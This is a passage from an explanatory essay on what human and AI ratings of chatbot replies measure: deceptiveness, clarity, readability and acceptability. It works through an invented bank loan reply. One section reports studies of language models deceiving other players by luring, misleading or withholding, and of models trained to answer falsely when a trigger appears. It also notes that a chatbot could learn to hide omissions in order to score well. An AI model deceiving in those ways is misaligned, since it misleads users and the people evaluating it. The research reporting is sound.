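Programs trained on the texts did no better with DeFaBel. On one of the older datasets, their F1 scores, which balance missed lies against false accusations, were 0.7 to 0.8. On DeFaBel they were close to 0.5, the level of random guessing, or lower. The researchers conclude that earlier successes probably came from quirks in how people had collected the data. When they gave language models a simple instruction to judge the texts, the models called most arguments truthful, often because the facts were correct. When the researchers told them to reason step by step, the smaller models leaned towards "deceptive" instead, so the verdict depended more on the instruction than on the text. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which newer ones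 have since replaced.

DeFaBel may be an unusually hard test. Participants wrote short arguments about matters such as what camels store in their humps, and they had little to lose. The researchers promised a bonus for persuasive writing whether the argument was sincere or not, so both kinds of argument could contain the same points. People who lie about something they have done have more to invent and hide.

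Across a wider range of texts, programs do better. In their 2026 meta-analysis, Loconte and colleagues estimate an average accuracy of 74.4 per cent for 3,653 programs when half of the statements are lies. This is close to the 70 per cent or so that people reach when they score texts by a fixed scheme. But there are several reasons to think that the figure overstates how well programs detect lying:

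- A quarter of all the reports used the hotel reviews, in which the genuine texts come from travellers and the fake ones from crowd workers. A program may learn to tell these groups apart without learning anything about lies. This could partly explain why Ott and colleagues' own program reached almost 90 per cent.
- Accuracy was 4.7 percentage points lower when researchers tested a program on a different dataset from the one it had learned from.
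- Accuracy was 5.7 points higher with labels based on an instruction to lie or be honest than with labels that someone could check for each statement.

More elaborate programs have hardly improved the results. Language models simply instructed to detect lies were 1.2 points less accurate than basic statistical methods. The literature search ended in March 2025, so this is weak evidence about the newest models.

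Even when a program detects deception better than unaided readers, letting people change its verdicts may remove the advantage. Loconte and colleagues' 2025 paper on accusatory judgments describes an earlier experiment in which a program was right 69 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule or adjust its verdicts. In their own experiment, 373 people judged statements after seeing the verdicts of a fictitious program. The higher the program's stated confidence that someone had lied, the further people departed from its verdict. The researchers suggest that people overestimate their own ability and are reluctant to accuse anyone. A bank that has its staff review an AI judge's accusations should therefore measure whether the reviews make the results better or worse.

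### Judging the answers of AI systems

Researchers can often record everything an AI system was told, which makes some kinds of deception easier to establish. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) had four language models play a game in which each chooses one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth more to a player who doesn't have to share it, and a player who chooses the fourth loses points. Only one player knows which room loses points, and nobody tells that player to deceive the others.

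Three AI judges labelled what each message stated or proposed, without knowing the players' roles or which room was dangerous. The researchers did not ask them or anyone else whether the informed player was being deceptive. A program combined the labels with the record of the game to classify that player's behaviour. It counted the behaviour as luring if the player had proposed the dangerous room to someone else, misleading if the player had made a false statement about a room's safety or its own knowledge, and withholding if the player had stayed silent. The three judges' labels led to the same category in 346 of 392 games. Three people also classified 24 of the games and matched the program's category 85 per cent of the time on average.

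By this method, the informed player was deceptive in 73 per cent of games, with a range from 6 to 100 per cent across eight models. The figure depends heavily on counting omissions. Almost all the deceptive games involved luring or withholding, and the program placed only one in the false-statement category. A test for explicit lies alone would probably have found very few deceptive games. Because the researchers report each category separately, readers can apply their own definition of deception.

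People who see only a text have much less information to judge it by. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, asked language models to write misleading stories about recent events and used an AI judge to select those that seemed credible and worth sharing. Human raters scored the selected stories only 0.287 points higher for trustworthiness, on a five-point scale, than the rejected ones. Two people then checked the facts in 150 of the selected stories. They found 114 true, 28 impossible to verify, 8 misleading and none demonstrably false, although the researchers had set out to produce misinformation.

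The two checkers' agreement also depended on the question. For 60 stories that both checked, they agreed poorly on the exact category (kappa 0.151), but only because one often wrote "true" where the other wrote "unverifiable". They agreed completely on whether a story was problematic, though few stories were. These results fit the idea that people agree better when they have a narrow question and a full record, as in the game, but they don't prove it, because the two studies used different tasks and measured agreement differently.

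AI judges can also look at more than the final answer. In *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026), the judge received a question, the correct answer, a model's answer and the reasoning the model had written beforehand. It had to flag attempts to mislead and ignore honest mistakes. On deceptive answers, its labels matched those of human annotators with an F1 score of 0.916. The judge therefore reproduces people's verdicts well, but this doesn't show that the verdicts are right, because people also have to infer the model's intent, which nobody can look up. Both the judge and the annotators would miss a deception that left no trace in the reasoning or the answer.

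Asad and colleagues also had the models report how likely each answer was to be correct and how firmly they could defend it. When people compared two deceptive answers, they said they would be more likely to follow the more firmly defended one in 78 per cent of pairs. The reports of correctness were more useful for detecting deception. When the models had not been asked for a falsehood, they rated a deceptive answer less likely to be correct than an honest one in up to 89 per cent of random pairings, with the AI judge deciding which answers were deceptive. This method fails if a model reports confidence in its own falsehoods, as some did after being trained to answer wrongly whenever a prompt contained a trigger such as a morning timestamp.

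### What to ask instead

A rater who answers "Is this deceptive?" has to judge what the text leads people to believe, whether that belief is true and what the author knew. The bank would be more informative if it had a separate question for each of these and each question went to someone who can answer it.

| Question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| "What interest would you pay in the second year?" | Customers who have read only the reply |
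| "Are the statements true, and does the reply give the rate after the sixth month?" | A trained checker who has the loan's terms |
| "What did the author know about the later rate?" | The author, or a record of what the author had been told |

If the author is a chatbot, the bank can check which documents the chatbot had and ask it several times, in neutral terms, about the later rate.

To measure how far the omission misleads customers, the bank also needs a comparison, because some people will misunderstand any text. Suppose 100 customers read the original reply and another 100 read a version that states the 30 per cent rate. If 70 in the first group and 15 in the second believe that the second year is interest-free, the omission misleads about 55 customers in 100. The bank can measure this even if no customer notices the deception and the author's intention is unknown.

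The checker needs the loan's terms because people rarely discover lies from the wording alone. Junger and colleagues describe a survey in which people recalled how they had found out about a lie. Most often they found out through information from someone else, and they had noticed only about 15 per cent of the lies when they heard them. In Junger and colleagues' own survey of Dutch adults, 69 per cent of 958 people who had avoided a fraud said they had recognised it as one. These are people's own explanations after the event, but they resemble the experience of rater C, who spotted the missing rate because of an earlier loan.

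Ratings of deceptiveness are still useful for measuring suspicion. If a bank's customers rate an honest reply as highly deceptive, the bank has reason to rewrite it, because customers may ignore accurate information they don't trust. But a low score is not evidence that a reply is honest, and a chatbot trained to get low scores could learn to hide its omissions better.

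## What do ratings of clarity measure?

The bank's five raters gave the loan reply an average of 6.0 for clarity, but the bank never told them what it meant by "clear". One rater may have found the sentence quick to read, another may have liked the order of the information, and a third may have felt sure of what the loan costs.

### One word, several properties

Researchers who evaluate machine-written text often use one word for different properties. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (2020), Howcroft, Belz and colleagues examined 165 papers from two conferences on text generation, published between 2000 and 2019. The papers contained 478 evaluations of a named or implied quality, under 204 different names. After comparing the definitions and the questions put to raters, the researchers concluded that the papers had measured 71 distinct properties. "Fluency" had 15 meanings,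 "readability" 10, "coherence" 8 and "clarity" 4.

Howcroft and colleagues regard four meanings of "clarity" as high agreement. But one of the four was whether a text correctly conveyed the information in its source, and a text can do that while being hard to read. Some papers that reported on "naturalness" or "usability" had actually measured clarity.

These counts are approximate, because 279 of the 478 evaluations did not include a definition and 311 did not include the question that raters answered. The researchers also tested their method on ten other papers. Even among the five researchers who agreed best, agreement on which property a paper had measured was low, with an alpha of 0.25.

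The table paraphrases some of their definitions and adds an invented loan text that fails on each.

| Property | A text has it if readers can... | A loan text that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | read it without going back | A 70-word sentence with the rate in a bracket |
| Understandability | work out what it means | "30% APR post-promo", for a customer who doesn't know the terms |
| Clarity | understand it without effort | A correct explanation that takes three readings |
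| Referent resolvability | tell what each expression refers to | "The bank repays your old lender, and it charges 30 per cent" |
| Wellorderedness | find the information in the right order | The rate comes after three paragraphs about the bank's app |

A bank that wants to fix its replies cannot learn from a low "clarity" score whether to shorten the sentences, explain the terms or move the rate to the top.

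### Teachers judging for pupils

The CLEAR corpus is a public collection of 4,724 excerpts from stories and informational texts, each with a score for how easy it is to understand. The education non-profit CommonLit and Georgia State University built it (Crossley, Heintz and colleagues, 2022, *A large-scaled corpus for assessing text readability*). They chose excerpts of about 140 to 200 words that American schools might use in grades 3 to 12, for pupils aged roughly 8 to 18.

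They then paid teachers $50 each to read 100 pairs of excerpts and choose the excerpt in each pair that a student would find easier to understand. Of the 1,198 teachers who finished, the researchers kept 1,116. They removed those who had chosen the same side of the screen more than 70 per cent of the time, had alternated between sides more than 20 times in a row, or had averaged less than ten seconds per pair. The ten-second minimum was lenient, since a pair contained about 360 words, which nobody could read properly even in 15 seconds.

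The remaining teachers made 111,347 comparisons, so each excerpt appeared in about 46. The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. The scores run from about −3.5 for the hardest excerpts to 1.5 for the easiest.

To test reliability, Crossley and colleagues randomly split the comparisons in half and calculated scores from each half. The two sets correlated at 0.63. By the Spearman-Brown formula, this implies a reliability of about 0.77 for scores based on all the comparisons. The scores can therefore separate easy texts from hard ones, but the order of two texts with similar scores may be due to chance.

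The validity of the scores is harder to establish, because no pupil read the texts for the study. The teachers had to imagine "a student", and those who teach nine-year-olds may picture a different reader from those who teach seventeen-year-olds. Crossley and colleagues found that teachers judged stories easier than informational texts, and recent texts slightly easier than old ones, as earlier research would predict. This supports the scores, though teachers may share the researchers' expectations. The researchers acknowledge that such judgments are subjective and probably contain errors, but *Crowdsourced and AI-generated age-of-acquisition (AoA) norms for vocabulary in print* later called the score "a gold-standard readability metric".

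### The Flesch-Kincaid formula

Schools and publishers often use a formula instead of asking anyone. The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the American school grade for which a text is suitable:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The loan reply is one sentence with 18 words and 25 syllables:

- 0.39 × 18 = 7.02
- 11.8 × 25/18 = 16.39
- 7.02 + 16.39 − 15.59 = 7.8

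A pupil near the end of seventh grade, aged about 13, should therefore be able to read it. The formula uses long words as a sign of difficult vocabulary and long sentences as a sign of complicated grammar. Both signs are often right, but a writer can lower a text's grade level without making it easier to understand.

| Sentence | Words | Syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| "After six months, you will pay interest of thirty per cent a year on the money you still owe." | 19 | 24 | 6.7 |
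| "The rate is the base plus the step, net of the floor." | 12 | 12 | 0.9 |

According to the formula, a first-grader could read the sentence about the base and the step, but an adult customer would know every word in it and still not know what the loan costs. Shuffling the words of either sentence would make it nonsense without changing its grade level.

### How well formulas and models predict the teachers' scores

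Crossley and colleagues compared several formulas with the teachers' scores. They also built a statistical model from 28 text features, such as how common and concrete the words are and how much neighbouring sentences share nouns. Word features were the strongest predictors.

In *Measuring and Modifying the Readability of English Texts with GPT-4*, Trott and Rivière (2024) asked two language models to rate how easy each excerpt was to understand, from 1 to 100. They also tested averages of how common a text's words are, how concrete they are and how early in life people learn them. The table shows how much of the variation in the teachers' scores each method explained.

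| Method | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Existing formulas, old and new | 23–34% |
| Three word averages | 36% |
| Model with 28 features | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 54% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58% |

If the reliability of the teachers' scores is 0.77, no method is likely to explain much more than 77 per cent of the variance in them, because the rest is noise.

GPT-4 Turbo's ratings correlated with the teachers' scores at 0.76, which Trott and Rivière point out is higher than the 0.63 between the two halves of the teachers' data. This comparison makes the model look better than it should, because the 0.76 uses scores based on all of the judgments, which are less noisy than the half-data scores behind the 0.63. A perfect predictor of what the teachers had in common would correlate with the full scores at about 0.88. The excerpts and their scores had also been public since 2021, so the model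 might have seen some of them in training.

*Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) compared formulas and programs on 1,000 CLEAR excerpts and four other datasets. On the CLEAR excerpts, Flesch-Kincaid put roughly 69 of 100 pairs in the teachers' order, and an AI judge about 80. Counting the difficult words did slightly better than Flesch-Kincaid. One program had been developed to score readability, but its scores barely followed the teachers' judgments. A related program scored "professionalism", meaning how much expertise a text requires, and its scores followed those judgments about as well as the formulas did.

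Readability formulas do worse on summaries that explain research to the public. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) reports that six of eight common measures, including Flesch-Kincaid, had correlations below 0.3 with people's judgments of these summaries. On CLEAR, most formulas had correlations above 0.5. Part of the gap may arise because CLEAR's school texts, for ages 8 to 18, vary more in difficulty than the summaries do.

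A low correlation between Flesch-Kincaid and the CLEAR scores doesn't by itself show that the formula is wrong and the raters are right. The US Navy commissioned Flesch-Kincaid in the 1970s, and its developers based it on 18 passages from training manuals and on reading tests taken by about 600 sailors. The sample was small and unusual, but the sailors had to show that they understood the passages. The CLEAR scores cover many more texts, but they record only opinions about what pupils would understand.

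Raters also consider things that syllable counts don't capture. Belem and colleagues studied the reasons raters gave for assigning 90 explanations to elementary school, high school or graduate level. Raters mentioned vocabulary most often. They also cited examples and analogies for elementary texts, and when schools and universities teach the subject for higher-level ones. Trott and Rivière told their raters to judge the passage and not the complexity of its topic. A simply worded paragraph about quantum physics could therefore get a poor score in the first study and a good one in the second, although both measured "readability".

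### Checking school texts written by AI

Developers of educational software now use language models to write reading passages, and they need to check whether a passage suits a particular grade. Learning Commons' *Student-facing Text* describes a dataset for testing the automatic evaluators that make this check. The dataset adds new expert ratings to part of the CLEAR corpus. Its first release, in September 2025, covered grades 3 and 4.

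In the Learning Commons data, each text has separate ratings for sentence structure and vocabulary, from "slightly complex" to "exceedingly complex" for pupils of a given grade. Literacy experts first agreed on ratings for about 80 texts per grade. Learning Commons used these ratings to select teachers with at least two years' experience, who then rated more than 200 texts. It combined the teachers' ratings with the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates how often each rater makes each kind of error and gives more weight to the more accurate raters.

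Separate ratings for structure and vocabulary are more useful to a writer. In the documentation's example, a sentence listing the planets has a simple structure, but most of their names count as advanced vocabulary for a third-grader. The raters also wrote down their reasons and listed the difficult words.

Learning Commons still used Flesch-Kincaid to find excerpts for approximately the right grades, so an easy text with long words could have been left out. The raters also saw a language model's notes about what pupils of that age probably know, and any errors in those notes could have misled all the raters. Learning Commons warns that few people rated each text. An evaluator that passes this benchmark has matched experienced teachers' opinions of human-written texts, but a developer would still have to test AI-written passages with pupils.

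### Feeling that one understands

People usually say simplified texts are clearer. Trott and Rivière had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite 100 excerpts from the CLEAR corpus to be easier or harder, and 59 people rated all the versions from 1 to 5. The easier versions averaged 4.48, the originals 3.97 and the harder versions 2.50. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers with a background in science or engineering preferred a language model's simplified version for "understanding" in 73 of 92 judgments.

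Neither result shows that readers learned more from the simplified texts. Trott and Rivière did not check whether the simplified versions kept the original meaning. In the study of scientific summaries, replacing technical terms with everyday phrases made some texts easier to read but less precise. A writer can make almost any text clearer by removing whatever is difficult. The loan reply may have scored as high as 6.0 because it left out the interest rate.

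Tests of understanding can give different results from expert judgments. Vajjala and Lučić (2019), in *On Understanding the Relation between Expert Annotations of Text Readability*, recruited 112 non-native English speakers studying at an American university. Each student read six newspaper articles that English teachers had rewritten for beginners, intermediate learners or advanced learners, and answered six questions about each. The average score was 4.26 out of 6. An article's level and the student's proficiency in English together explained only 5.3 per cent of the variation in scores. The level made no statistically significant difference.

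The simpler versions may still have helped. Every question needed the same answer for all three versions, so the researchers could not ask about details that the teachers had removed. The students could also look at the text while answering four of the six questions. They may have had to work harder on the advanced versions to get the same answers, but Vajjala and Lučić did not analyse the reading times they had recorded. An earlier eye-tracking study they cite found that less proficient readers fixated more on difficult texts.

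Reading time and eye movements measure effort more directly than ratings do. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) tested how well formulas, commercial systems and language models predict how easily adults read English texts. All of them were poor predictors compared with simple properties of the words. But short reading times are ambiguous. Customers might read the loan reply quickly because it is clear, because they are skimming it, or because they don't notice that anything is missing.

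Comprehension questions also measure several things. In Vajjala and Lučić's study, students who did well on questions about facts stated in one place tended to do slightly worse on questions that required combining information from different places (a correlation of −0.28). Each article had only two questions of each type, so these scores are rough. Questions that required inference were the hardest. For example, a customer could correctly say how long a loan's interest-free period is and still be unable to work out the cost of the loan.

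*Two-Pronged Human Evaluation of ChatGPT Self-Correction in Radiology Report Simplification* (2024) distinguishes how well people understand a medical text from how well they believe they do. The researchers asked laypeople whether they thought they understood a sentence from a report and how serious the condition was, then asked again after adding a simplified version. They considered quizzing people on the medical meaning, but patients may mainly need to know whether a finding is urgent. The answers can show that a patient is still unsure, but they cannot show that a patient has confidently mistaken a serious condition for a harmless one, which is more dangerous.

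Customers, like Schroeder and colleagues' crowd workers, can feel that they understand better without giving better answers. The bank can check for this by asking them what the loan costs and how sure they are of their answer. In the earlier invented comparison, 70 of 100 customers misunderstood the original reply and 15 of 100 misunderstood the version that states the 30 per cent rate. With the question about certainty added, their answers might divide as follows:

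| | Sure and right | Sure but wrong | Unsure but right | Unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reply | 20 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Reply with the rate | 60 | 10 | 25 | 5 |

More people feel sure after reading the original (80, against 70), so it might be rated higher if people were asked only about clarity. But 60 of those 80 are wrong about the cost, and they have no reason to ask the bank before they sign, as unsure customers might.

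## What do ratings of acceptability measure?

The bank's five raters gave the loan reply 6, 6, 2, 5 and 5 for acceptability. Rater C probably gave it a 2 because C thought a bank shouldn't leave out the interest rate. The English is unlikely to have been the problem, since the reply is a well-formed sentence. Another rater may have taken the question to be about wording and given a 6 because the sentence reads smoothly. Researchers use "acceptability" in both senses. Linguists use it to mean how natural a sentence sounds to a speaker of the language, while people who study norms or chatbot safety use it to mean whether an act or a reply is permissible.

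### Acceptability and grammaticality

Linguists treat acceptability as a perception. *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample* (Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida, 2013) explains that speakers can report how good a sentence sounds, but have no conscious access to the mental grammar that contributes to this impression. Calling a sentence *grammatical* is a theoretical claim that the rules of the language allow it. Acceptability and grammaticality usually, but not always, coincide.

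| Sentence | Do the rules allow it? | Does it sound natural? |
|---|---|---|
| "The bank lends money." | Yes | Yes |
| "The loan the customer the bank called wanted was cheap." | Yes | No |
| "More customers have applied for loans than I have." | No | Yes, at first |
| "The money bank lends the." | No | No |

The second sentence means that the bank called a customer, the customer wanted a loan and the loan was cheap. Most readers lose track because three nouns come before the first verb. The third sentence sounds fine until readers try to work out what it compares. Nobody can observe grammaticality directly, so linguists infer it from acceptability and have to rule out other reasons for a low rating, such as the sentence being hard to process or describing something absurd.

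### CoLA

The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) is a widely used test of whether AI systems can tell good sentences from bad ones. In CoLA, "They can sing" is labelled acceptable and "many evidence was provided" unacceptable. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, took its 10,657 English sentences from 23 textbooks, articles and other works by linguists. They copied most of the labels from the judgments that the linguists had printed next to their examples, and didn't ask raters for any. Someya, Sugimoto and Oseki (2023), in *JCoLA*, built a Japanese collection of 10,020 sentences in the same way.

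CoLA covers only some of the reasons people find a sentence odd. Warstadt and colleagues kept sentences with errors of word form or structure and some with errors of meaning, such as "Kim persuaded it to rain". They removed sentences that are odd only because of how the world works, such as "Bill fell off the ladder in an hour", and sentences that only break rules taught at school, such as the one against ending a sentence with a preposition. The labels therefore measure something closer to grammaticality than the corpus's name suggests.

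To check the labels, Warstadt and colleagues had five doctoral students of linguistics judge 200 of the sentences. The students' majority verdict matched the label for 87 per cent of the sentences. Labelling every sentence acceptable would match 70.5 per cent of CoLA's labels. The correlation between the majority verdicts and the labels, using a measure that allows for this, was 0.71. The researchers attribute one or two percentage points of the 13 per cent mismatch to errors in scanning the books, and the rest to missing context or differences of dialect. Individual students agreed with the majority 93 per cent of the time, so they agreed more with one another than with the published labels.

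### Do untrained speakers agree with linguists?

Linguists often rely on their own judgment and that of a few colleagues to decide whether a sentence is acceptable. Critics suspect that knowing the theory influences these judgments. Others reply that experts are better at ignoring irrelevant matters, such as whether the sentence describes something implausible.

Sprouse and colleagues tested how often untrained speakers agree with linguists about which sentences are worse. They drew 150 contrasts at random from the 2001 to 2010 issues of a leading journal, *Linguistic Inquiry*. Each contrast pairs two closely matched types of sentence, one of which linguists consider worse. They tested eight versions of each pair, most with new wording, and recruited 936 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. A third of the participants chose the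 better sentence in each pair, a third scored single sentences from 1 to 7, and a third used magnitude estimation. About 100 people judged each type of sentence in each task.

The researchers dropped one duplicate, leaving 149 contrasts. In the choice task, 141 of them (95 per cent) matched the published result, with a margin of error of between five and six percentage points. The figure ranged from 85 to 99 per cent across the tasks and statistical methods. Two contrasts were reversed in all three tasks, and two showed no difference in any.

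Sprouse and colleagues stress that the 95 per cent figure does not show which method is better, because linguists and untrained speakers can make the same mistake, and either could be right where they differ. The study also covers only American English and the simplest kind of judgment, which makes up about half of the English examples in the journal. FORRT's *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated studies, reports that a successful replication in 2016 found contrasts ranging in size from very large to small or nonexistent.

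People can also find one sentence better than another when both seem awkward, or both seem fine. This matters for CoLA, which labels each sentence separately. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, had crowd workers rate 100 sentences from a syntax textbook, whose author had marked half of them as bad. The other half scored higher overall, but many of those sentences scored lower than some of the ones marked bad.

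### What a yes/no label loses

Lau and colleagues also needed sentences that were bad to different degrees. They took 500 sentences from a collection of British English and used Google Translate to turn each into four other languages and back to English, which gave them 2,500 sentences including the originals. They asked crowd workers how "natural" each sentence was, so that they would not apply grammar rules. The table shows part of one sentence after each translation, with the average rating of the whole sentence on a scale from 1 to 4.

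| Translated into | Part of the result | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| (original) | "their firepower was deadly" | 3.69 |
| Spanish | "their firepower was mortal" | 3.00 |
| Norwegian | "their firepower fatal" | 2.40 |
| Chinese | "When the Indians to hunt" | 1.79 |
| Japanese | "firepower they were fatal" | 1.18 |

If a developer labels everything rated above 2.5 as acceptable, the Spanish and Norwegian versions get opposite labels, although their ratings differ by only 0.60. The Norwegian and Japanese versions, which differ by 1.22, get the same label. Ranking the three worst versions correctly would not improve a model's score on these labels.

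This loss occurs when the developer keeps the majority verdict and discards the count, not when raters are asked a yes/no question. Lau and colleagues collected ratings with two options, with four options and, for a tenth of the sentences, with a slider. The averages from the three formats correlated at 0.92 to 0.94, because the average of about 14 yes/no answers is a graded score. If 8 of 14 people call one sentence natural and all 14 call another natural, the shares are 57 and 100 per cent, but the majority verdict is the same for both.

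Warstadt and colleagues defend yes/no labels by arguing that linguists usually choose clear examples. Lau and colleagues object that any graded property looks sharp if one picks only extreme cases, as height would in a group of very tall and very short people. They also tested whether individuals perceive degrees of acceptability or whether graded averages come only from people giving different firm verdicts. On the slider, people often chose middle positions for sentences, as they did for pictures of people of different weights, but they rarely did so when asked how even or odd a number was. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove that grammar itself comes in degrees, since strict rules could combine with other influences to produce graded impressions.

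But a middling average can still reflect disagreement among raters. White and Rawlins (2020), in *Frequency, acceptability, and selection*, found examples in MegaAcceptability, their collection of ratings for 1,000 English verbs in 50 sentence structures. 727 crowd workers rated the 50,000 sentences from 1 to 7, with five ratings per sentence. One example is "Someone told that something happened", which received middling and varied scores, apparently because some speakers require "told" to have a listener ("told someone that") and others don't.

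White and Rawlins deliberately used vague words such as "someone" and "something" wherever they could, because a rater who sees "I believed the table" may reject the strange idea and not the structure. However, vague words may lead raters to imagine different situations. In a pilot with 30 verbs and 115 people, two raters' scores had an average rank correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.64 in an earlier study that used ordinary sentences. White and Rawlins had expected about 0.52 after simulating the earlier study without the effects of particular wording. They could not calculate the same figure for the full collection.

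### Can language models predict the ratings?

Frequency alone is a poor guide to acceptability, so developers can't save money by replacing ratings with counts from a large body of text. White and Rawlins counted how often verbs occur in each structure, using data from over 900 million words. These counts explained less than a third of the variation in their acceptability ratings, since speakers accept many combinations of verb and structure that they rarely encounter.

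A language model can also assign a probability to a sentence it has never seen, but Lau and colleagues explain why this probability cannot serve as an acceptability score. "I saw a yak" is about as acceptable as "I saw a cat" but much less probable, and long sentences are less probable than short ones. A fixed cut-off would not separate acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones either, because the probabilities of all possible sentences add up to 1. At most 100 sentences can have a probability of 0.01 or more, for example, while a language has no limit on its number of acceptable sentences.

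One of the corrections they tested, called SLOR, compares the sentence's probability with the product of its words' individual frequencies and then divides by length:

SLOR = (log P(sentence) − log P(words taken separately)) / number of words

With invented probabilities and logarithms to base 10, it works as follows:

| Sentence | log P(sentence) | log P(words) | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I saw a cat" | −8 | −12 | (−8 + 12)/4 = 1 |
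| "I saw a yak" | −10 | −14 | (−10 + 14)/4 = 1 |
| "Cat a saw I" | −14 | −12 | (−14 + 12)/4 = −0.5 |

The sentence about the yak is a hundred times less probable than the one about the cat, but both get the same score. For the 2,500 translated sentences, the correction raised the correlation between a neural network's scores and the average human ratings from 0.32 to 0.53. An individual rater's scores correlated with the average of the others' at about 0.7. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), a review, reports 0.70 to 0.74 for two later models, BERT and XLNet, which are early examples of the type now in general use. It also reports that people's ratings bunch together when they see a sentence within a text, so a model that predicts ratings of isolated sentences may overstate how much an awkward sentence bothers someone reading a whole reply.

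Developers can now also ask a model to rate sentences. *For GPT-4 as with Humans* (2025) had GPT-4 rate questions such as "Who did Marcus write a letter?" from 1 to 7, using material that people had already rated. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) compares models' answers with scores based on their probabilities, using generics, which are statements about a kind, such as "birds fly". The answers of six fairly small models correlated with people's ratings at 0.51 to 0.84, while the probability-based scores reached only 0.29 to 0.46. Probability-based measures did better in *Causal Drawbridges* (2026), where they correlated at 0.54 to 0.80 with people's judgments of questions about one half of a joined phrase, such as "What did she go out and buy?". The last two studies used different sentences and models, so their figures do not show which kind of sentence is easier to predict.

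Probabilities seem most useful for comparing two versions of the same sentence. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) reports that the probabilities of the good and bad sentence in a pair rise and fall together, because both depend largely on the shared content. This correlation weakens as the sentences differ more in meaning. Comparing within pairs removes much of the effect of shared content. Such comparisons are only relative, as *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian test of this kind, acknowledges for its human judgments.

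*If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) tested four models by having them judge if-then sentences five times each. The models' answers were consistent, but neither consistency nor a high correlation with human ratings guarantees that they match people's. A model that scored every sentence two points above the human average would correlate perfectly with it, yet a minimum score of 5 would let through sentences that people rate 3.

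It is also hard to tell which property a model has learned. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences using a model's internal activity. The probes also responded to other things that affect acceptability. People who rate sentences likewise cannot separate grammar from everything else that makes a sentence sound odd.

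### Ratings of conduct

*Social Chemistry 101* (2020) introduced a large collection of judgments about everyday behaviour. Workers on Mechanical Turk read short descriptions of situations and wrote rules of thumb about them, for example that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning. Among other things, they also judged how good or bad the behaviour was and how many people would agree with the rule. The last judgment is a guess about other people's opinions, which can differ from the rater's own.

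The situations came from two Reddit forums, one for confessions and one where users ask whether they behaved badly, and from an advice column and a set of everyday stories. These sources favour situations that somebody found worth telling. Fifty people judged each rule in a subset of 400. The public dataset does not describe the raters, so *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) had to request their gender, age and income from the dataset's creators. Anyone using only the public files can't tell whether judgments of the same rule differed by age or income.

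*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes Delphi, a model trained on these judgments to answer users' questions about whether an act is right or wrong. Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million examples from Social Chemistry and three other datasets. One covers moral judgments, another adds short stories, and the third covers racism, sexism and other social bias. Crowd workers had supplied the judgments in all four datasets, and Delphi's developers used them unchanged. The Norm Bank therefore combines different properties, as "clarity" does. Running a blender at dawn may be rude without being immoral, and people may consider a biased remark polite even if it is immoral.

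*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects to treating such data as a source of moral knowledge. Delphi learns the probability of each judgment given a description of a situation. If the training works perfectly, Delphi will answer as the people behind the data would have answered in a poll, so we should not expect it to acquire a general sense of ethics. If most of those people were wrong about something, predicting their judgments more accurately would make Delphi more likely to repeat their mistake.

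Delphi's creators presented the examples as "descriptive judgments", meaning a record of what people think, and defended the system as a research prototype for studying such judgments, not a source of moral advice. This answers the charge that they had mistaken a poll for a moral theory. It doesn't fully answer the complaint about how the system worked, because a user who asked about an act was told something like "it's wrong", not that most of a certain group of crowd workers would call it wrong. Most of those workers could call an act wrong even if it isn't. *A Word on Machine Ethics* points out that the team also called the Norm Bank a "moral textbook" for machines, and people consult a textbook for right answers.

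More recent collections, such as PluriHarms and OpenAI's study in 19 countries, often cover chatbots instead of people's everyday conduct. Their questions are closer to the decisions developers face. But the answers still record what the participants think a chatbot should do, and a developer needs a reason to let those people's views settle the matter.

### Why agreement means different things

Speakers agree about clear sentences because they learned the language from one another and need it to make themselves understood. According to Sprouse and colleagues, people also judge automatically whether a sentence sounds good or bad, and they cannot suppress that impression. A person who reads "many evidence was provided" can notice that it sounds wrong without weighing any interests.

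Researchers also choose raters who are likely to agree. Sprouse and colleagues excluded participants who had not grown up in the United States or whose parents had not spoken English at home. White and Rawlins removed four people whose native language was not English. Few would object to these exclusions, because both studies make claims about native speakers' English. Speakers of different dialects can disagree about a sentence and each be right about their own dialect.

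It is less obvious whose ratings of conduct should count. People also agree about clear cases here, such as whether a bank may steal from its customers. But if one customer thinks the bank may leave out the later interest rate and another thinks it may not, they disagree about what the same bank should do, and unlike speakers of two dialects, they can't both be right. If the bank removed the second customer from its panel, agreement would rise only because the bank had decided in advance that the first was right.

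The average therefore depends on who takes part. The bank's five raters gave the loan reply a mean of 4.8. If half of the panel had once had such a loan and answered like C, and the other half had averaged 5.5 like the other four raters, the same reply would have had a mean of 3.75, below the middle of the scale. If the bank had instead asked how natural the sentence sounds, recruiting more people like C would probably have made little difference.

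## What should be done when raters disagree?

Suppose a 74-year-old customer asks a bank's chatbot how to set up mobile banking, and it replies, "Many older people find the app confusing, so you may want to ask a younger relative for help." The bank asks ten people whether the reply is acceptable. The six who are under 50 say yes, and the four who are over 70 say no.

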